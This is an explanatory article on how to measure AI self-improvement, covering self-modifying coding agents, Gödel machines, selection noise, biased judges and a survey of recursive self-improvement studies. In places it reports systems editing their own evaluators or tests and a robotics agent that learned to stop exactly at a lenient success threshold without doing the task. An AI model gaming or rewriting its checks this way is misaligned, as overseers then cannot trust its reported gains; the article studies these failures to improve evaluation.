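# Measuring an AI system's capacity to modify itself, as distinct from its performance on tasks

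## What self-modification is and how it differs from task performance

Self-modification means that an AI system makes lasting changes to its own parts and then runs with those changes in place. Much of the interest in it comes from the possibility that a system that got better at changing itself could make its next changes better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the idea more precise by defining recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than only raising its performance on tasks. A system can gain in one of these without gaining in the other.

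Most of the systems that researchers now study for self-modification are agents built on foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and put to many uses. By itself it only turns an input into an output. To carry out a task it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and Σ is the harness.

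Researchers usually score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent must edit a body of program code to carry out an instruction. An agent that solves 40 of every 100 tasks scores 40%, which is its downstream task performance.

Much of what looks like self-improvement does not change the agent. An agent may find and fix a mistake in its own answer, but if its notes are lost when the task ends, it starts the next task unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore count only durable changes to θ or Σ.

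### One turn of the loop

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of a self-improvement loop as three functions applied in order: P builds a candidate version of the system, F collects feedback on the candidate, and R selects what to retain. The next round starts from whatever R retains. In each round, somebody or something must propose a change, implement it, test the result, and accept or reject it.

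*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simple example of self-modification called SICA. Each round starts with the best agent so far, judged by benchmark score (half the weight), dollar cost (a quarter) and running time (a quarter). That agent reads an archive of all earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code. The loop then runs the new version on the benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive with its scores. If the new version is the best so far, it modifies its own code in the next round.

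The changes were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could alter a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow, so it soon wrote itself tools for editing part of a file. At round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. On 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose unevenly from 17% to 53%, with 38% at round 4, 27% at round 8, 47% at round 9, 27% at round 13, and 53% at round 14. These are development scores, which the loop uses to decide which changes to keep, and they come from a single run. A held-out test, on tasks that played no part in choosing any version, would be better evidence that the last agent beats the first. But it would not show whether the round 14 agent writes better changes than the first agent did.

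Self-modification loops differ in which parts of a system they can change. The lightest change is to the prompt. GEPA, one of the methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, reads records of an agent's runs and proposes revised instructions. Another method in the survey, ReasoningBank, changes memory by distilling strategies from successful and failed attempts and storing them for later use. SICA changes harness code. Training data and weights tend to change together, as in SEAL, where a language model generates its own training material, trains on it, and uses the resulting task score as a reward for learning to write better material. Some recent set-ups let the agent choose what to change. The instructions in *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for running such loops, permit the agent to train the model, modify the harness, or do both.

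A loop may also change its improver, the part that proposes the changes. In SICA, the improver and the task agent, which does the downstream tasks, are one program, so every edit affects both. In the earlier system ADAS, they are separate. The improver writes task agents but never modifies itself, and Robeyns and colleagues decline to call that self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), on skills for embodied agents, makes the same distinction about its own method. Each version of a skill package builds on the previous one, while the weights, prompts and tools of the model that writes the packages stay fixed for the whole run.

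A self-modifying system can also change the test used to measure it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the system altered its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. When the test changes between rounds, the scores are no longer on the same scale, and a rising curve may reflect only a more lenient test.

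### From proof to benchmark scores

An idealised version of the loop predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts out with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher generates pairs, each a candidate rewrite with an attempted proof, until it has proved a statement of this form:

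*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present code and go on searching)

It then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the present code and continuing to search, so it already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching has the higher value is therefore also a proof that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber's central theorem follows: if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite that the machine carries out is globally optimal with respect to *u*, and the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good only in the short term. The left-hand side likewise counts everything the new code will go on to do, including further rewrites. In a Gödel machine, then, skill at tasks and skill at self-modification are not separate objectives,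 because one quantity covers both.

The machine must skip any improvement that it cannot prove is worthwhile. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. Some proofs would be easy, such as Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Switching to the faster version uses negligible resources, so it is worthwhile whatever the exact utilities are.

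Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to a language-model agent will help. For example, a tool for running tests seems useful to a coding agent, but a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse an agent that works with another, depending on how its model was trained. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but it tests each new version on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof, much as evolution tries out mutations.

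That made the idea practical, but a benchmark score measures only how well a new version does today's tasks. It doesn't account for the changes that version will go on to make, as the Gödel machine did.

### Two agents, two rankings

An agent can perform better than another on tasks but be worse at improving an AI system. Suppose agent A scores 50% on a coding benchmark and agent B scores 40%. An experimenter gives each agent a copy of the same third system, which scores 30%, and the same budget, say ten proposed changes and a fixed amount of computing. A's best version scores 32% and B's best scores 36%. B therefore improved the system by 6 points and A by 2, although A's own benchmark score is 10 points higher than B's.

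The experimenter has measured self-modification capacity, which is how much better a system can make itself, or a copy of itself, from a given start within a given budget. Chen and colleagues write the expected gain as *g*(*s*, *I*), for an improver *I* that works on a system *s* with a fixed budget. Here *g*(*s*, A) = 2 and *g*(*s*, B) = 6, and the expression does not include the 50% or the 40%.

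Suppose each agent then modified its own code and the gains stayed constant. After two rounds, A would still lead by 54% to 52%, but after three, B would lead by 58% to 56%. An evaluator who stopped after round two and kept the agent with the higher score would have discarded the one that was improving faster.

The assumption of constant gains is generous. A crude system has easy faults to fix and a polished one has few, so the same improver can produce large gains from one starting system and little or none from another. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a system can also outscore its predecessor without getting better at improving, because it has gathered more experience or began from a stronger position. That is why the two agents in the example had to work on the same third system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) accordingly targets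 the later gain over a shared starting point and leaves the final score to ordinary task benchmarks.

### Five claims

Chen and colleagues distinguish five meanings of "the system improves itself", and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A better final system | The last version does the tasks better than the first. | The last version beats the first on a held-out test, with equal resources and a grader that does not share the errors of the development score. |
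| Accumulation | Gains build on earlier gains over successive rounds. | Scores on one fixed held-out test rise across the versions that the loop retained. |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when it starts over. | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop from the same start each end in a held-out gain, and the researchers report the spread. |
| A better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one. | In a same-start comparison, both improvers get the same starting system and budget, and the later one's successors do better on a held-out test. |
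| Compounding | The improver's own ability to improve keeps growing, so that later rounds yield more for the same cost. | A series of same-start comparisons shows a growing advantage over a stated number of rounds, with all costs counted. |

The claims are not successive levels. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three, as many useful systems do. An improver can also get better while the scores in its own run level off, because the system it works on is nearing the top of the benchmark. And a loop can produce a gain by the end of every run without gaining in every round.

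Only the last two claims concern self-modification capacity, and compounding requires much more than a better improver. If B in the invented example were a later version of A, its 4-point advantage would mean the improver had gotten better. Compounding would require a descendant of B that added more than 6 points from the same start at the same cost, and the trend would have to continue for as many rounds as the claim covers. Permission to edit the improver is not evidence for either claim, since an agent could also make its improver worse.

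### Why coding is a special case

Robeyns and colleagues expected the first truly self-improving agents to be coding agents, because agents consist of code. To modify its harness, an agent must navigate a codebase, edit several files and check that nothing has broken. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified require much the same work, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark may also get better at modifying itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues state as a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine that a higher coding score indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify.

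The skills needed to solve coding benchmarks and to modify oneself overlap only partly. A benchmark problem states the task, whereas an agent modifying itself must first decide from records of its failures what is worth changing, which is more diagnosis than programming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people handled part of this diagnosis by turning the agent's test logs into an instruction. In one of its two experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications and OpenAI's o3-mini took the benchmark, so the score measured the agent's harness running a different model from the one that had modified it.

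Outside coding, there is less reason to expect that an agent that gets better at its task will also get better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not teach it to edit its own program. The researchers also ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two other jobs, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and designing the reward signals that train a simulated robot. Its median test score was 0.0 on both. After the researchers rewrote the instruction procedure, which proposes changes to the agent, by hand for each job, the medians rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The zeros are weaker evidence about task performance and self-modification than they seem, because the starting agent failed at paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format. But the contrast does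 show that the instruction procedure, which people had built for coding, did not carry over to the other jobs and that people had to repair it.

SICA shows another way that the ability to self-modify can differ from task performance. When Robeyns and colleagues ran it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the scores barely changed, although the improver was the same kind of coding agent that had done well on SWE-bench Verified. The underlying o3-mini model already scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself, and in many runs the agent simply passed the question to it. This left even a competent improver little to improve in the harness, so a flat benchmark score would be a poor guide to what the same improver could do with a system that had more room for improvement.

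## What a rising benchmark score can prove

Zhang and colleagues took the Darwin Gödel Machine's rising coding scores as evidence of better coding and, with it, of "the capacity for further self-improvement". Development scores alone do not even establish that coding improved, and a loop can run for any number of rounds without producing evidence that it has become better at improving itself. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues proved three results that explain why, then checked how many of 114 studies had run the tests needed to answer these questions.

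### Gains that come from selection

An agent built on a language model rarely solves exactly the same set of tasks on every run of a benchmark, so its score varies a little between runs even when the agent hasn't changed. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will therefore tend to keep lucky versions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

To see how large the effect can be, write the development score of a version *c* as

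*r*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *e*(*c*)

where *u* is the version's true expected performance and *e* is the error in measuring it. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that starts with one system and scores *N* proposals, all of them useless: every proposal has exactly the same *u* as the starting system. The loop accepts a proposal whenever its score beats that of the version it currently holds. The errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ.

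This loop would appear to work. It accepts the *i*-th proposal only if that proposal's score is the highest of the *i* + 1 scores so far, counting the starting system's. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(*i* + 1), and the expected number of accepted proposals is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

That comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

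The loop ends with the version that had the highest of all *N* + 1 scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected gain over the starting system is σ times the expected maximum of *N* + 1 standard normal draws. For 99 proposals that maximum is 2.51, so noise of 2 points produces a false gain of 2 × 2.51, or about 5 points. Such a run would show about four accepted changes and a five-point rise, all from luck. The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates scored, regardless of how many rounds the loop runs. With 1,000 useless proposals, it would be about 6.5 points.

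Testing the first and last versions on held-out tasks removes this effect. The last version's luck on the development tasks does not carry over to the held-out ones, so the expected gain there is zero. This assumes that the errors of the held-out test average out to zero for whichever version the loop selects.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on SICA, the coding agent whose score on 50 problems rose from 17% to 53% over 14 rounds. Even if each version had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of a score would be about 7 points, and the best of 15 equally good versions would beat the first by about 12 points on average. The actual rise was 36 points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The rise could still come from changes that help only with those 50 problems.

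In real loops, the false gain can be smaller or larger than the model predicts. It can be smaller because all versions usually face the same tasks, so their errors partly move together. If the errors moved together perfectly, the loop would accept nothing. It can be larger because an improver that reads records of its failures can tailor changes to the particular tasks in the set, which the model leaves out. The evidence on how much this tailoring matters in practice is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system that automates research on training models. When its researchers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases. Chen and colleagues also cite studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions, where repeated use of the same test data led to less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

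Researchers can also measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and seeing how far the score rises.

### A held-out test with the same bias

A higher score on fresh tasks can still mislead if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. Suppose a language model judges the outputs in a loop and gives undeserved credit for long answers. The loop will select versions that write longer answers. If the same model also grades the held-out test, those versions will score well on it too.

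To describe this, Chen and colleagues split the development error into a systematic bias *b* and random noise. They write the error of the held-out test as λ*b* plus its own noise. The number λ measures how strongly the held-out grader shares the bias of the development judge. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way, and 0 for a grader whose errors have nothing to do with *b*. Take the held-out gain and subtract the true gain. If the held-out noise averages zero for every system that the loop could select, only the shared bias remains:

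expected held-out gain − expected true gain = λ × E[*b*(final system) − *b*(starting system)]

Suppose the loop accepts four changes, and each adds one point of undeserved credit from the grader. If the same grader marks the held-out test, the measured gain is 4 points too high. If a different grader with half of the same bias marks it, the gain is 2 points too high. Adding more tasks does not reduce this error, which depends only on the amount of undeserved credit and how much of the bias the test's grader shares.

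A model from another company doesn't necessarily have a low λ either. In one self-play experiment, the judge passed more and more answers while their hidden accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a panel of experts who have shown that they agree, or a fixed set of labeled examples. Such references are easy to find for code and mathematics, but they often don't exist for open-ended work such as essays or research plans.

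Two systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues show that scores can depend on the grader. In MASS, a single model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks that grade answers by running code fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its graders along with its agents. When its researchers removed the system's own grader from the panel that scored mathematical proofs, the evolved prover no longer beat a human-engineered one, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

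### Why two improvers need the same start

Suppose the held-out test is sound and the gains are real. If the system gains 0.1 in an early round and 0.8 in a later one, the larger gain does not by itself prove that the improver has gotten better.

Recall that *g*(*s*, *I*) is the expected gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget. A loop changes the system and the improver together, so each round reveals *g* only for the improver and the system that happened to occur in it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, here called X and Y, that both score zero. The earlier improver worked on X and the later one worked on Y:

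| | Starting from X | Starting from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | not observed |
| Later improver | not observed | 0.8 |

One possibility is that Y is simply easier to improve, and that any improver would gain 0.1 from X and 0.8 from Y. The two improvers are then equally good. Another possibility is that the starting system makes no difference, and that the earlier improver would gain 0.1 from either system and the later one 0.8. Both explanations fit the two observed numbers perfectly. The difference between those numbers is the sum of two parts:

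*g*(Y, later) − *g*(X, earlier) = [*g*(Y, later) − *g*(Y, earlier)] + [*g*(Y, earlier) − *g*(X, earlier)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the later improver, and the second is the advantage of the easier start. We know only that they add up to 0.7, because both contain *g*(Y, earlier), which was not measured in the run. Measuring it requires giving the earlier improver a copy of Y. If the gain is 0.8, the later improver is no better than the earlier one, and if it is 0.1, the later improver accounts for the whole difference. Chen and colleagues call this same-start comparison a swap test.

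Their general result assumes that the state of the system, including whatever part of its history matters, determines which improver goes with it, so each state occurs with only one improver. For any theory on which some improvers are better than others, one can then construct a second theory on which the choice of improver never matters. The second theory assigns to every improver the gain that the loop's own improver achieves from the same state. The two theories differ only on pairs of state and improver that never occur, so they predict the same records for every run, whatever its length and wherever it starts. Running the loop again, however many times, therefore can't show whether the choice of improver matters.

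Actual loops may not fit the assumption exactly. Random updates can leave two runs with the same system but different improvers, which would provide some of the missing information. Researchers could also assign improvers to systems at random, or justify an assumption about how the two interact. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits nearly fit the assumption, and for these loops a same-start comparison is the most direct way to get the missing information.

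The starting systems must be identical, and equal scores do not ensure that. For example, X and Y were different systems, but both scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected two comparisons for this reason, though earlier readings of the studies had counted them as starting from the same system. In an experiment from *Hyperagents*, the task agent moved to the new domain along with the improver, and in SwarmRSI the later improver carried over parts of earlier solutions. The budgets must also match, and the resulting systems need a held-out test, since otherwise the more successful improver may only have been luckier or better at producing what the judge scores highly.

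The mathematics also requires that an improver can work on a system other than its own. That is simple when the improver is a separate module. When the improver and the task agent are one program, as in SICA, an experimenter can have an early version and a late version each modify a copy of the same third system. Either way, the result holds only for the starting systems the experimenter chose. A later improver might do better than an earlier one with a crude system but not with a polished one, so a researcher who claims a general advantage should average over a stated set of starting systems.

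A frozen-improver comparison is easier to run and shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But after the first few changes, the improvers in the two runs are working on different systems, so the comparison may not show which improver would do better with the same system.

### What 114 studies tested

To find out how often researchers run these tests, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 submitted up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. They dropped surveys, purely theoretical papers and proposals, and kept studies whose researchers had built a loop, run it, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. A loop that failed still counted. This left 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive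 self-improvement. The figures below are for those 90.

| Claim | Test | Studies that report the test |
|---|---|---|
| A better final system | Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | Evaluation beyond the development tasks at several rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | Two or more runs of the whole loop, each with evaluation beyond the development tasks | 20 of 90 (22%) |
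| A better improver | Same-start comparison with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |

In 81 of the 90 studies, the researchers evaluated their system on more than the development tasks. But in 27 of those, the separation between development and test tasks is incomplete or unclear, most often because the researchers also used the test tasks to choose something, such as which version to report. In 73% of the studies, the researchers either ran their loop once or didn't report how many times they ran it, so readers can't judge how much the result would vary between runs.

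Researchers claim a better improver in 26 studies, 23 of which include a supporting comparison. Four of these use a matched same-start comparison, and three use a same-start comparison without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compare a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine make some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator or testing against a different method. The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23. Most of those results therefore support the value of some adaptive part of the system without showing that a later improver beats an earlier one.

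The 60% figure is probably too high. In the first round of coding, a language-model assistant read each paper and proposed 30 codes with pointers to the supporting passages. A human coder who had not seen those codes then read a random sample of 30 papers. The two disagreed on 177 codes, and a third reader, who did not know which answers were the human's, sided with the human on 174 of them. Of the 29 sampled papers that stayed in the survey, the assistant had found properly separated evaluation in 66%, but the settled figure was 41% (95% interval 26% to 59%). Of the 22 that call their own system recursive self-improvement, 45% had properly separated evaluation and 14% had evaluated two or more reruns.

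The count of reruns is more reliable, since the assistant and the human coder agreed on that item in 97% of cases. The count of four same-start comparisons does not depend on the assistant's reading of the experiments, because a separate human coder assessed every study that claimed a better improver or appeared to contain a relevant comparison. That coder's classifications of the type of comparison matched the earlier coding for 81% of the studies before disagreements were resolved.

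The survey records only what papers report, so it counts an unreported experiment as missing. It also covers only papers that use one phrase, and researchers who use it may work differently from others in the field. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works that another survey had picked as representative, only two of which were in their own search results. The pattern was similar. Of the 20 works, 45% had fully separate evaluation and 25% had evaluated reruns. Eight claimed a better improver, and one of those eight had run a matched same-start comparison.

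### How much of a gain carries over

Only 10 of the 90 studies report development scores and outside scores for the same rounds, so in most cases no one can tell whether the two diverged. Among all 114 studies, Chen and colleagues found 24 whose own experiments show development gains that carried over only partly or not at all.

The clearest example comes from Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, who studied loops that rewrite the harness around a fixed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The loop developed its harness on 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB. The researchers then tested the result on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of other office work. An ordinary loop, which keeps whatever scores best, did well on its own tasks and gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks:

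| Harness | Development tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Mean of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| After an ordinary loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| After RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The ordinary loop's gain shrank from 3.4 points on the development tasks to 2.0 on similar tasks and 0.6 on different ones. A held-out test drawn from the same benchmark would have revealed only half of the full drop. The new harness also used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, averaging 3.80 million per attempt at a task compared with 1.56 million for the original.

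RRSI is designed to prevent this. It limits how many edits a single proposal may combine, and tightens the limit as the run goes on, to make it easier to tell which edit helped. Before testing, a critic, which is also Claude Opus 4.8, reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers. The loop measures its own noise by scoring the unchanged harness several times, and it rejects a candidate whose score falls below the best so far by more than that noise. A candidate that uses more computing must show a large enough gain to justify it, and the loop targets parts of the harness that have stopped helping for deletion. The resulting harness gained the least on the development tasks and the most elsewhere, so comparing the two loops by development score would have led to choosing the wrong one.

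A model judge scores Harvey LAB and two of the three other benchmarks, so a shared bias could account for some of the gain. Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on engineering design, where simulations score the work. RRSI gained 4.9 points on its development tasks and 4.3 on a different engineering benchmark, which makes judge bias a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues record no evaluated reruns of the loop, so luck in a single run is harder to rule out. The same fixed model proposed the edits throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence that an improver got better.

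Gains can also shrink from one round to the next. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the system used the model's mistakes on 3,000 feedback questions to build three alternative batches of 10,000 new training questions. It trained a copy of the model on each batch and kept the copy that did best on a separate selection set. Over three rounds, the error rate on the feedback questions fell from 39.63% to 21.33%, with drops of 6.9, 6.0 and 5.4 percentage points. But the average score on seven outside benchmarks rose by 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third.

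By the third round, scores on the feedback questions improved nearly as much as before, while scores on the outside benchmarks had almost stopped rising. Four of the seven benchmark scores fell in that round, one of them only slightly. The final gain of 0.38 is also small compared with the standard deviation of 1.40 that Wang and colleagues report for the score after the first round. Scores on the selection set showed the slowdown better than the feedback questions did, with the winning copies scoring 42.66, 45.08 and 46.03. In the last round, the winner beat the runner-up by only 0.13, so luck could have decided the choice.

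These shrinking gains do not show that the improver got worse, because a model that has already had two rounds of training may be harder to improve.

In the *Mendel Gödel Machine* of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a coding agent rewrites its own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but draws on more evidence. One kind of edit uses the agent's attempts at several tasks. Another uses a comparison between its attempt at a task and that of an agent from a different branch of the archive. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on the 60 development tasks rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two held-out benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, the final harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. A harness evolved by a rival method lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

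The held-out gains are good evidence that Liu and colleagues produced a better agent. The remaining 30 points or so could also reflect real improvement, because the held-out benchmarks contain different and possibly harder problems, and ten points on one test may not represent the same progress as ten on another. The equations for selection and bias assume that development and held-out scores share a common scale. Without one, nobody can tell how much of a gap comes from overfitting and how much from harder tasks. The 40 held-out legal tasks in RRSI are useful because they come from the same benchmark as the development tasks.

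In the most extreme case in the survey, Jiaming Wang ran a robotics loop for 123 rounds, and the robot never succeeded at the target task. The loop accepted a new skill only after the skill had passed replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. But one of the tests counted a reach as successful if the robot's hand came within a certain distance of the object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance.

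### A stricter rule for accepting changes

A held-out test protects a result only until the loop starts using that test to decide which changes to accept. Researchers who can't create new tasks for every round need a safe way to reuse the same ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE, which lets the user set the probability, such as 95%, that every change accepted over the entire run is a real improvement.

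Standard statistical corrections can handle a loop that tests many candidates over many rounds. They fail when the improver learns from the results, because later candidates are then partly fitted to the evaluation set, and it no longer measures them fairly. REUSE therefore lets the improver study a separate set of development tasks without restriction, but reveals only which candidate won on the evaluation set, if any, and withholds the scores and the failed tasks.

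This restriction makes the possibilities countable. Suppose that the loop tests *K* candidates per round and has accepted *p* changes before round *t*. Those changes could have come in any of C(*t* − 1, *p*) combinations of rounds, where C counts the ways to choose *p* rounds out of *t* − 1, and each could have been any of *K* candidates. That gives C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories. Since the improver learns nothing else from the evaluation set, each history fixes in advance which candidates it will propose next. REUSE divides the permitted risk of error, α, among all the comparisons that could ever arise:

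δ = α × *w* × *v* / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1))

Here *w* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v* = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)) are weights that keep the total risk at or below α however long the loop runs. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, each comparison is allowed a risk of about 0.0016 in the first round and about two in a billion in the tenth round, after two accepted changes.

For tasks with a pass or fail result, the test considers only those on which the candidate and the current system get different results, and counts how many the candidate passes. If the candidate were no better, it would pass each of these with a probability of at most one half. REUSE accepts the candidate only if that many passes would be improbable enough by chance, using part of δ as the threshold. It uses the rest of δ to make a cautious estimate of the size of each improvement, and adds up these estimates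 to give a guaranteed minimum improvement for the whole run.

The guarantee makes small improvements hard to detect. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the rule can reliably detect is about √(2*d* × ln(2/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share on which the two systems get different results. With 2,000 tasks and a *d* of 10%, that is 2.7 points in the first round and 4.5 in the tenth round of the example above. With the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, it would be 5.3 and 9.1 points. Many changes to a harness raise the score by less than that, so a loop with a small benchmark would reject many real improvements.

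The researchers tested the rule on a problem with plentiful test data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples, with 30 runs for each size. Another 50,000 examples were used to check whether the accepted changes were real improvements. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules, including ones modeled on SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, were false, compared with none under REUSE. The final programs were still about equally good, with REUSE finishing within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The false changes evidently did little lasting damage in this setting, so the benefit of REUSE was mainly in showing which gains were real.

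To adopt the rule, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine would need a second set of tasks that the improver never sees, because their improvers read results from the same tasks used to judge which versions are best. A less demanding approach is to tolerate an occasional mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) introduces a method called TRUST that controls a "false evolution rate" across rounds. This rate is modeled on the false discovery rate, which statisticians use to limit the expected share of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of even one. TRUST also lets the user set how large a loss to tolerate, and it uses a language model to identify promising candidates, to which it applies a less strict test.

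Such rules protect against selection, but not against a biased grader. REUSE defines an improvement as a higher expected score, so if a judge overrates long answers, the rule can certify a change that only makes answers longer. Its guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the evaluation set. The ordinary loop in the RRSI experiments gained 2.0 points on new legal tasks, but even if such a gain were certified, it would not show whether the harness had improved at other office work.

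## Experiments that freeze the improver

An improver that never changes can still raise a score, because the loop keeps its good proposals and discards the bad ones. To test whether changes to the improver add to the gain, researchers can run the loop once with an improver that can change along with the rest of the system, and once with the original improver writing every edit. Both runs start from the same system and use the same tasks, the same rule for choosing which version to edit, and the same number of rounds. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), freezing the improver separates the effect of a better search procedure from the effect of more search.

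SICA has a simpler design, in which one program both does the tasks and edits itself. Robeyns and colleagues report no run in which the first version wrote all the edits, so it is unknown how much of SICA's gain depended on it getting better at editing itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes a run with a fixed improver. The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a foundation model with frozen weights, a tool that runs commands, and a tool that views files or overwrites them whole. Each iteration produces one new agent, and a run lasts 80 iterations.

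An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, which holds every earlier version that can still edit code. Each version gets a weight:

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

*α* is the share of benchmark tasks that a version solves, and *n* is the number of working children it already has. A version's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all versions. Suppose the archive holds three versions. One solves 50% of the tasks and has no children, another solves 50% and has four children, and the last solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.047, so their chances are 77%, 15% and 7%. The formula favors versions that score well and have few working children, but low-scoring versions can still be chosen.

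Another model, OpenAI's o1, decides what the parent should change. It reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the attempted solution, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It then lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up as a feature request. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, and the result is the child. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, an edit could in principle include the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

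The child then takes ten benchmark tasks, and the loop discards it if they show that it can no longer edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that passes takes another 50 tasks. If it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it takes 140 more. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, a child must solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks to go on to the next 50.

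The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the development tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the loop had never used. Some edits resembled SICA's, such as tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a single passage. Others changed how the agent worked, for example by having it attempt a task several times and use another model to pick the best solution.

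The 50.0% is a development score. Better evidence that the agents improved comes from tests that the loop did not use, in which Zhang and colleagues moved the finished agents to another benchmark or gave them another model:

| Agent developed on | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
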